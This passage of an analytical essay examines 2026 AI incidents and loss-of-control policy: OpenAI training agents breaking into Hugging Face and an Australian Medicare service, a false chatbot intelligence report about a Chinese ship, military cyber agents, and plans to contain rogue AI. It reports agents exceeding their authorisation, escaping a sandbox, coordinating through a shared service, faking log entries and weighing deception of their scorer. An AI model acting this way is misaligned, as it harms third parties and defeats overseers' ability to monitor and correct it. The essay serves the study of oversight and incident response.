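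Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, later said that the agents stole no critical data. That seems generous, given that they took source code and credentials. According to *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, ETN's Finnish report on his talk, Wolf said the security team noticed a large number of simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. Because the attempts ran in parallel, the team could tell that this was no ordinary human attacker.

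The commercial AI models that Hugging Face first tried refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving its systems.

The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut the agents out. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. OpenAI's security team did not yet know about the attack.

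On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered the connection by accident while investigating a 19 July alert about agents attacking its own infrastructure. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

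Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in, even though both companies were cooperating and the attackers had made little effort to hide from human investigators. It also depended on OpenAI finding the evidence and disclosing it. A government or criminal group in the same position could have destroyed the files and said nothing. The probability of correct attribution, *p* in the first section's deterrence condition, was high here mostly because the responsible party confessed.

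### The Medicare case and other incidents

OpenAI's agents had also entered Australian government websites without permission during training in June. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, a Czech report, describes the most serious case, which involved the statistics service of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find how much the state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. When the model could not find the figures, it gained access to non-public parts of the service, ran commands there and downloaded internal files and credentials. OpenAI said the model did not reach patient records.

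The Medicare case did much less damage than the Hugging Face attack, but it may be more revealing, because a question about spending on skin medicines gives a model no reason to attack anybody. ExploitGym instructs a model to hack something, so it is not very surprising that the hacking went beyond the task.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September and admitted that it should have told the Australian authorities about its first findings sooner. On 4 October it added the National Parks and Wildlife Service of New South Wales to the list of affected bodies, bringing the total to five. It is also setting up a group of independent Australian experts to recommend by the end of the year how to improve incident reporting and the protection of government systems. For about three months, an American company's AI agent had been inside a foreign government's system and that government had no explanation from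 the company. Australia is an ally of the United States, but if the two countries had been rivals, officials who discovered such an intrusion might well have suspected an intelligence service.

Other developers' agents have taken similar unauthorised actions. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

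The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, so at most about one run in six involved such an action. OpenAI later said that incidents involving the institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. METR has also collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by large AI companies' agents, including escapes from tests and made-up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Unlike the institute's figures, METR's list cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

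### Pauses and a lawsuit

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the known workloads that used the research model and its close relatives, although staff found another version still running six days later. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models meant for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

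OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The rule seems to have failed in an early case. On 20 September, according to a lawsuit described by IBTimes UK, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI has since paused training and tests in which its most capable models use tools, and plans to resume them once it has stricter safeguards.

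California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. Bonta's office argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

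The suit shows that deterrence may still work when the attacker is an AI system, provided that the system has an owner. The agents had no assets to lose, so the threat of penalties has to work on OpenAI, which has substantial assets. However, the penalties California seeks may be too small to deter the company. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently and reach a much higher total. The injunction California also seeks could be a bigger threat, since it could restrict how OpenAI tests its models.

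### Whether OpenAI lost control

By the broadest definitions, OpenAI lost control of the agents attacking Hugging Face from 11 to 19 July, because it did not know what they were doing and so could not direct or correct them. Once it knew, it could stop them, and responders began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. The incident is probably a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues, since Hugging Face contained the attack and nothing disclosed so far suggests damage anywhere near $1.4 billion. It falls well short of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

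Neither account contains evidence that the agents had lasting aims of their own. Even their more elaborate projects were ultimately aimed at passing ExploitGym. But the projects outlived individual agents, so shutting down one agent, or even one model, does not necessarily end what it started. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access.

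There is also little sign that agents resisted being stopped. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some decided to wait, apparently mistaking the lockout for a technical fault. OpenAI did not report any agent copying its own model to outside computers, which would have made a shutdown much harder.

The agents' attempts to falsify their own records are more troubling. METR found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, all of them apparently small experiments. In the reasoning METR saw, the agents considered deceiving the automated scorer but never human reviewers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked entries METR found in the records OpenAI gave it, unless the two are describing different logs. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack,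 to analyse most of the material, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

The agents' reasoning also bears on whether the threat of shutdown could deter an AI system. Gruetzemacher's argument for deterrence by failure depends on the system weighing its chances, and at least one agent did so. It abandoned an experiment on the scorer because it put the possible benefit at under 5 per cent and the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20 per cent. Other agents went ahead with experiments that would probably end their own runs. Several had concluded that they could no longer pass and so had nothing left to lose, and other agents sent messages urging them to sacrifice themselves for the group. The threat of shutdown may therefore do little to deter agents like these.

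### A new threat or poor test security

Many of the people closest to the attack play down the idea that the AI was hostile. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. His colleague Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, OpenAI gave agents with reduced safeguards a hacking test in which some tasks were probably impossible, connected the agents through a shared service and let the test continue after an alert. Any sufficiently capable software would then have caused trouble, and the remedy is better sandboxes and stricter supervision. Anthropic's breaches, which the company attributed to misconfigured tests, also fit this reading.

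OpenAI offers some evidence for it. In later experiments, running the models with the instructions and software of its public products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But this may be less reassuring when agents share what they find. A hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers would have left seven, and the attack on Hugging Face grew rapidly after a single agent found a way in. However, most of the 700 joined because others had already made progress, so with fewer agents looking for a way in, the attack might never have started.

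The alternative view is that the incident was an early, mild instance of the loss-of-control threat. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and described it as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. On this view, the agents' lack of malice is not very reassuring, because they understood that Hugging Face was off limits and attacked it anyway to improve their chances on a test. A more capable system with a more important goal could do the same.

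The strongest evidence for this second reading is the Medicare case, in which the task had nothing to do with hacking, and OpenAI's finding that such behaviour increased during training. That finding suggests that the problem lies partly in the models and that a better sandbox would not eliminate it. The first reading is still right about the immediate causes, and it explains why the damage stayed limited. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents both took place in training or testing, without the full safeguards of a public product. It would be much harder to blame test security for a similar attack by agents that had those safeguards in place.

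## A false AI-written report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and officials found the error only when military aircraft were already in the air. The danger came from people relying on a chatbot's wrong answer, not from an AI system escaping or disobeying anyone.

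### What is on the record

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. No official has publicly confirmed it, and the details come from people CNN did not name. Four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. In one source's judgement, the report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Articles such as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarise CNN's reporting, so they do not confirm it independently.

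Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the intelligence about the ship originated, responded to CNN. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Defense Department official neither confirmed nor denied the story. The official said the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

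Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate with unrestricted access. Their letter, as quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, relies on press reports and refers only to "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a confident answer that the model made up. An investigation could produce the first account that does not depend on CNN's sources.

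The Pentagon's public announcements make the story plausible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to give the department's three million staff access to AI models "at all classification levels", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Hale (2026) noted in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that 1.5 million of them were using GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, by June. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) describes agreements, announced on 1 May, under which eight companies would supply AI for classified networks. An analyst who put secret intelligence through a chatbot that spring may therefore have been doing roughly what the department wanted.

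### From the chatbot to the boarding party

The steps below follow The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. All the checks in the right-hand column except the last are suggestions, and nobody has reported whether anyone tried them.

| Step | What happened | What could have caught the error |
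|---|---|---|
| Question | An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and it misidentified the cargo | Comparing the answer with the manifest and the original intelligence |
| Report | The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report | Marking which claims came from a chatbot and citing the evidence for each |
| Distribution | The report circulated within the military | A second analyst confirming the cargo from an independent source |
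| Order | Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to board | Asking for the underlying evidence before sending forces |
| Final review | Officials looked more closely, found the error and stopped the operation | This review did catch it |

The analyst had the best chance of catching the error, because the question was about a particular manifest and the analyst could check the answer against it. But the chatbot had combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals), and it is unclear how much of that material the analyst had read.

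The second use of AI may not have introduced any new mistake, but it seems to have done as much damage as the first. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, it put the answer into the format that commanders are used to trusting. A commander who saw a chatbot transcript would probably have asked how anyone knew what was on board, but the finished report looked like the work of an analyst who had already asked.

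It is also unclear what prompted the final review. If military procedure requires one before any boarding, the procedure worked, though late. But the next false report could get through if someone reviewed this one only out of curiosity.

### Why human approval may not amount to control

Militaries often respond to worries about AI by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves any important decision. Several people were in the loop in the Chinese ship case, but Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argues in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* that they simply passed the error on. Thorne attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems, which affects experts as well as novices. In 2003, for example, the operators of American Patriot missile batteries accepted the system's misclassification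 of two allied aircraft and shot them down.

Having several people approve a report gives less protection against errors if only one of them examines the evidence. Suppose an analyst, a reviewer and a commander each have a 60 per cent chance of noticing a false claim if they examine the evidence independently. If all three do so, the chance that they all miss the claim is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent. If only the analyst examines the evidence, and the other two approve the finished report because they assume somebody has checked it, the chance that the claim gets through is 40 per cent.

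Lack of time has a similar effect. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the spread of AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster, and one of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." If a tool drafts a report in a minute and checking it takes an afternoon, checking is the obvious step to cut.

Approval can also fail when commanders do not act on a warning. The senators' letter cites an American strike in February on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 children and adults. Report, an Azerbaijani news agency, writes in *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) that CNN had reported that commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. The senators refer to public reports that an AI targeting platform used the old data, but no published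 investigation has established what part AI played.

Thorne wants AI output to be clearly labeled and checked against independent sources before anyone acts on it. The second proposal seems much stronger. The Pentagon's platform has 1.5 million users, so a large share of reports may soon carry a label, and readers would learn to ignore it. An independent check takes time, which the military hopes to save by using AI, but it could be reserved for reports that might lead to the use of force. According to CNN's sources, the government has no single standard for verifying AI output.

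None of this shows that AI has made American intelligence less accurate overall. Analysts made serious mistakes long before chatbots, and AI may also prevent some by reading far more material than a person can. CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but nobody has published an error rate for reports written with AI or for comparable reports written without it.

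### An AI error between two rival states

The ship incident fits poorly with the claim that conflict between humans and machines will replace rivalry between states. The chatbot had no aims. Its error was dangerous because the United States was at war over Iran's nuclear ambitions and already regarded China as a rival, so a report of nuclear components on a Chinese ship was both alarming and easy to believe. If the same false report had been about a Norwegian ship, the United States would probably have called the Norwegian government about it.

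A boarding might not have led to war. The Maritime Executive expected a significant diplomatic incident, a more cautious estimate than that of CNN's source. But the United States would have had to persuade China that armed Americans had boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. This differs from the attribution problem in RAND's exercise, since China would have known who boarded the ship and doubted only the stated reason.

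Chinese state media reacted mildly. An article in the state-run Global Times, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), quoted analysts who called for the two countries to work together on AI safety. This reaction may be weak evidence of how Beijing would have responded if American forces had boarded the ship in the spring, without a CNN story explaining why.

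Defenders of the human-against-machine view can fairly reply that they are predicting what much more capable systems will do, and that a chatbot's mistake in 2026 has no bearing on that. But the incident counts against the stronger claim that rivalry between states fades as AI becomes more dangerous, because at least for now, AI errors can make that rivalry more dangerous.

### Whether smaller wars make loss of control likelier

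War may in turn make people more likely to lose control of AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) considers this possibility for every kind of war except those between great powers. That includes civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state, so it covers the Iran war's type of conflict. The paper appeared in August, a month before the CNN story.

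They start from the common assumption that such wars matter much less than great power wars as a source of catastrophic risk. Against it they set the possibility that the two are within a factor of ten of each other, and they examine three hypotheses about what smaller wars do:

- H1: they make great power war more likely.
- H2: they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism.
- H3: they increase the expected harm from loss of control over advanced AI.

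For H1, one of their models multiplies a chain of factors:

**smaller wars × share that draw in great powers × share of those that create pressure to escalate × (1 − share that leaders then de-escalate)**

They write the result as a probability, but it is easier to understand as the expected number of great power wars over some period. Suppose there are 50 smaller wars in a decade, 10 per cent draw in great powers on opposing sides, 40 per cent of those create pressure to escalate, and leaders defuse 95 per cent of the cases with that pressure. The expected number of great power wars is 50 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.1. If leaders have less time or worse information and defuse only 90 per cent, the number doubles to 0.2. These figures are invented, but they show why a small decline in leaders' ability to defuse crises could matter a lot.

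The evidence for H1 is mostly historical. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. They say that no proxy war escalated to great power war during the Cold War, and they attribute this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded and was helped by having hours to decide. A sceptic could read the same record as evidence that the risk was low. If CNN's account is right, the ship incident is a modern example of the mechanism they describe, in which bad information in a smaller war almost causes a confrontation between great powers.

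In support of H2, they cite the spread of skills from war zones. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. They acknowledge that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread so far, and that attacks were already rising before reports of cartel members seeking drone training in Ukraine.

H3 has the least evidence, and Kempkey and colleagues call it the most speculative of the three. They think a formula for it would give falsely precise numbers, so they instead describe three ways a war could make loss of control more likely or more harmful. Armies under pressure may deploy systems before anyone has made them safe. Governments short of staff may give AI systems more information and authority, which a misaligned system could use for its own ends. In the confusion of a war with many human and AI participants, people may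 not notice that a system is out of control, or may be unable to stop it.

All three depend on weaker states or armed groups obtaining dangerously capable AI systems, and the paper does not forecast when that might happen. Each could also turn out to be weak. Commanders usually want predictable weapons, and AI could make monitoring easier as well as harder.

The Chinese ship case only partly supports the argument about hasty deployment. American forces used AI faster than they could check it. But Hegseth had announced his strategy in January, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* dates the start of the war to late February. Ynet attributes the hurry partly to fear of falling behind China. So great-power rivalry had created much of the pressure before this smaller war began, which is roughly the view Kempkey and colleagues set out to challenge.

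Overall, they conclude that the usual assumption is poorly supported for H1 and H2, and that H3 needs more research. This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because they never estimate the risk from great power war and so cannot say whether the gap is larger or smaller than a factor of ten. Their probability judgements also cover only whether a risk rises, so one that is "highly likely" to rise may rise very little.

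### Autonomous military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, focus on one type of weapon, a military AI agent that would plan and carry out cyber operations without human involvement. They think states will want such agents for two reasons. Threatening another country's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful way to coerce it. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", retaliating automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders or cuts it off from the network. This might appeal especially to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect these incentives to push governments to field agents before fully testing them.

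They consider such an agent more dangerous than a rogue robot because software needs no fuel, ammunition or repairs and can copy itself to many places. A robot that went out of control would run out of supplies or break down after doing limited damage, much like an industrial accident. An agent built to attack power grids would also have a harmful purpose from the start. It could cause a catastrophe without superintelligence or a hidden goal if it continued its mission when nobody could call it off.

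A dead hand would strengthen deterrence by making punishment more certain, but it would also have to identify the attacker by itself. In the Chinese ship case, someone rechecked the intelligence and stopped the operation. An automatic system that received an equally false report would strike the wrong country unless its designers had built in another check.

The evidence that such agents are possible is stronger than the evidence that anyone is building them. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous one. They cited AI tools or experiments for each of the seven stages in a standard description of a cyberattack. The evidence was weakest for the last stage, in which the agent has to decide for itself how to achieve its objective in an unfamiliar network. They thought the remaining work was mostly combining existing tools. The attack on Hugging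 Face a year later supports this view, since AI agents carried out a multi-stage break-in that nobody had ordered.

Dubber and Lazar's claim about copying is weaker. A large AI model needs powerful and fairly scarce hardware, so an escaped agent could not run on just any computer it reached, and defenders might find it by watching the data centres that could host it. Smaller models would loosen this constraint. The claim about incentives is also open to doubt, because a government has good reason to fear a weapon that might attack its own power grid. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have signalled that they want to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It is much less certain that states would be equally careful with cyber weapons, which they use far more often and mostly in secret.

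Dubber and Lazar propose that governments stop these agents from spreading to other actors, research ways to disable one that has gone rogue, and make critical infrastructure more resilient, in part through backups that do not rely on computers. The backups look like the safest choice, because a hospital or waterworks that can run by hand is also better protected against an ordinary cyberattack by a state.

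## Emergency plans for losing control of an AI system

If a dangerous AI system escaped human control, a government would have to detect the event, confirm it, put someone in charge, contain the system, warn others and then recover. Smith and colleagues report that players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a detailed plan for this before any crisis. RAND's main study of what such a plan would need (Somani and colleagues, July 2025) mostly identifies gaps. Gruetzemacher's May 2026 paper builds on that study and is much more specific about containment and recovery, but it leaves out detection, confirmation and cooperation between countries. Both are researchers' proposals rather than official plans.

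### Detecting and confirming the event

The developer would probably notice a loss of control first, because it has records of what the system did. According to Somani and colleagues, detection currently relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few checks by independent evaluators. A model may behave differently in a test than in real use, and there may be nobody monitoring a privately altered copy of an open-weight model. Somani and colleagues recommend better tests, mandatory reporting, protection for employees who raise concerns, and tracking of computing resources. Tracking might be the most useful of these for finding a system that has already escaped.

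The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators and a severity scale. At the highest level, 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give officials time to spot the signs. Events at OpenAI only partly fit that expectation. Warning signs built up for weeks, but the attack on Hugging Face escalated within hours of starting. A government that relied on periodic reports from developers would have missed the attack itself.

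Reporting rules also help only after somebody has noticed a problem. OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack about a day after discovering it, so a 24-hour deadline that started on discovery would have changed little. A lower threshold for what counts as an incident might have helped more. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes one for the United States. A developer would make a "national security case" for its system, and any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours.

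Under this rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the alert in late June, when its agents gained administrator access to an internal service, because this access would weaken almost any claim that the tests were secure. However, the agency would also receive many reports of minor problems and would need enough experts to sort them.

Confirmation means establishing that the system is outside its operators' control, and that the cause is not, for example, a hacker or a malfunction that staff can fix. It is unclear who would do this. The developer has the expertise but also a reason to play the problem down. An outside agency would need access to the developer's systems and records, which the proposed incident regime would give it. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree beforehand on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Without that agreement,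 even honest investigators could reach different conclusions from the same records.

Gruetzemacher claims the response should still work even if detection and confirmation work poorly. That seems optimistic, since he also says the most drastic measures require extremely confident verification, which he admits may not be available quickly.

### Deciding who is in charge

Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk, and that there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. A company could therefore handle an incident internally for days while officials who might intervene know nothing about it. Somani and colleagues want developers to write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly.

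The legal powers are also unsettled, at least in the United States. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes the White House's AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that leaves open questions about implementation and legal authority. An official who wants to shut down a private data centre needs to know in advance which law allows it, because a company that doubts the order may consult its lawyers before complying.

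Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have practised responding to a simulated AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which they played cabinet members. Such exercises can reveal that two ministries each expect the other to take charge, but cannot give either ministry the power to act.

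Gruetzemacher proposes that more severe measures require higher authority. A developer could isolate its own system, but shutting down a country's power supply would need approval at the highest political level.

### Containing the system

Containment means cutting an AI system off from what it needs to keep operating, which could include data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Gruetzemacher recommends different methods for accidental and adversarial loss of control.

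For accidents, he proposes circuit breakers, automatic mechanisms that interrupt a process when it exceeds a set limit. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors use them to shut down. If many AI systems were reacting to one another faster than people could follow, breaking the connection between them might be enough to end the problem. A circuit breaker should also disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails.

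An adversarial system would adapt to whatever people did, so he proposes responding with a series of increasingly severe measures. Each would stay in place until experts verified that the threat was gone. He sorts the measures into three classes.

| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Automatic off switches, isolation, required human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using another AI system against it |
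| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting networks, denying the system computing power, an international response |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries at once | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm |

Developers and data centre owners could carry out most Class 0 measures themselves. Class 1 would require national regulators and network operators, and Class 2 would require heads of government. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

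The scheme has two important gaps. It does not explain how to tell an accident from an adversary during the event, although the choice of method depends on this. Class 1 also assumes that the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, which would not be true if the system had spread to many consumer devices.

He suggests that a government should use a given class of measures only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage those measures would cause. This does not account for the chance of a false alarm. A fuller rule would be to act when:

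**q × D > K**

Here *q* is the probability that the alarm is genuine, *D* is the damage that containment would prevent if it is, and *K* is the damage that containment would cause. Suppose shutting down a region's data centres would cost $20 billion and prevent $100 billion of damage if the alarm is genuine. The shutdown is worthwhile if the government is more than 20 per cent sure that the alarm is genuine. For a Class 2 shutdown that costs $2 trillion and prevents $2.5 trillion of damage, the government would need to be more than 80 per cent sure.

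Waiting for better evidence raises *q* but may lower *D*. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. If a delay reduced *D* in the first example from $100 billion to $40 billion, the government would need to be more than 50 per cent sure to justify the shutdown. Preparation lowers the certainty needed. If there were no delay, and backups at hospitals and banks cut the cost of the shutdown to $5 billion, 5 per cent would be enough. These figures are invented, but they show why Gruetzemacher expects leaders to act sooner in a country that can withstand a shutdown.

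### RAND's options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an extreme case in which a rogue AI threatens humanity and has spread around the world or is about to. It covers only measures with global reach that the United States could conceivably take quickly and alone.

| Option | Likely effect on the rogue AI | Cost to people |
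|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions at high altitude | Very uncertain, since buildings would shield much of the equipment | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | Could slow its spread and coordination, but would not remove it | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and utilities |
| Specialised AI tools | Speculative, and perhaps too weak against a capable opponent | Less direct damage, but people could lose control of the tools too |

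The electromagnetic pulse seems by far the worst option. In Vermeer's rough example, affecting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 nuclear explosions, which would look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear attack. The pulse could also hurt people more than it hurt the rogue AI if the AI had protected robots or backup copies, because people would have destroyed the electronics they needed to fight it. Players in RAND's exercise and in the Canadian workshop raised this option, and Vermeer's analysis suggests they were right to hesitate.

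The internet has few central points that anyone could switch off. American organisations mostly manage parts of its addressing system, so the US government could shut those parts down more easily. But they exist largely for human convenience, and a capable AI system might do without them. A broader shutdown would need many companies and governments to cooperate, and responders would then have to organise the rest of the operation without the internet.

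One kind of AI tool would multiply across computers and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. The other, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and delete it. Strict limits on a tool might cause it to lose to an opponent that has none, but without them it could become a second rogue AI. The tool would have an advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used. Vermeer considers tools of this kind more likely to work than the other options. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed the study, thinks they would be more useful for removing a system after containment, because they cannot immediately cut off the things it depends on.

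Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably offer no reliable solution, that countries should coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The first conclusion depends partly on which options he considered. He excluded local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better wherever people could identify specific targets. His pessimism therefore applies to a system that has already spread worldwide, and it strengthens the case for acting before that happens.

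### Warning others and recovering

A country that detects a rogue AI would need to warn others quickly, because the system might already be running abroad. Gruetzemacher recognises the need for international cooperation but does not say how the warning should work. Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests using existing institutions so that nobody has to negotiate a treaty during a crisis. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI. A United Nations office could write protocols for cross-border incidents.

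After a summit between the United States and China in September 2026, Washington announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel is useful only if the governments know what has happened. In Australia's case, OpenAI took about three months to explain an intrusion, which suggests that companies may cause the longest delays.

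Containment does not remove an AI system, so responders have to make sure it is gone before they reconnect networks. Gruetzemacher calls this threat neutralisation and warns that an adversarial system could leave dormant copies that restart once people relax. OpenAI had a much milder version of this in July, when agents used what earlier ones had left behind. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" to check them. Replacing the affected hardware would be safer but extremely expensive, and he doubts anyone would do it unless the damage was close to existential.

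The companies that run power, communications and supply chains would do most of the recovery work, with governments setting priorities. Recovery becomes harder the longer the checks take. Losing digital systems for several days could severely disrupt supplies of food and medicine. The US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for national resilience, but Gruetzemacher notes that the public cannot tell whether its plans would work after a nationwide loss of infrastructure. He also argues that a recovery that restored electricity but concentrated political power would be inadequate.

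He mainly recommends reducing these costs in advance. Power stations could keep physical off switches that nobody can bypass remotely, and robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation. Governments could also prepare emergency food supplies. He says such measures are politically feasible and could begin immediately, which is probably true of food supplies and backup power. But he also wants experts to draw up a complete list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, and he admits it is unclear which organisation could manage this project.

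### Limiting AI agents beforehand

Stix and colleagues focus on what people allow an AI system to access, because researchers still understand too little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They want to limit three things, illustrated here with an electricity company that uses an AI agent to schedule repairs.

- *Deployment context* is the system's intended use together with the environment in which it operates. In the example, it is scheduling repairs inside a company that runs critical infrastructure. The company should treat this as high-stakes and check whether one failure could spread to other systems.
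- *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities that let the system affect the world, such as email, a repair database or a connection to the controls of the power grid. The agent does not need the grid controls to schedule repairs, so the company should remove that connection.
- *Permissions* are the authorisations that determine how the system may use its affordances. The agent might be free to read the database and draft a schedule but need a manager's approval before it sends out a crew.

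The general principle is to give a system only the access it needs to do its job. Stix and colleagues add that a more advanced system might persuade poorly informed users to give it more access.

A company can apply this approach today without solving any scientific problem, but the Hugging Face attack shows where it could fail. Some of the agents recognised that they had no authorisation to enter Hugging Face's systems and did so anyway, so limiting permissions only through instructions offers little protection. Removing an affordance is more reliable, but people first have to recognise that it is one, and OpenAI's staff did not intend the shared software service to be a message board.

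Commercial pressure also works against the approach, since an agent that can do more is usually worth more to its owner. Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to eventually lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They therefore recommend emergency response plans as well as limits on access.

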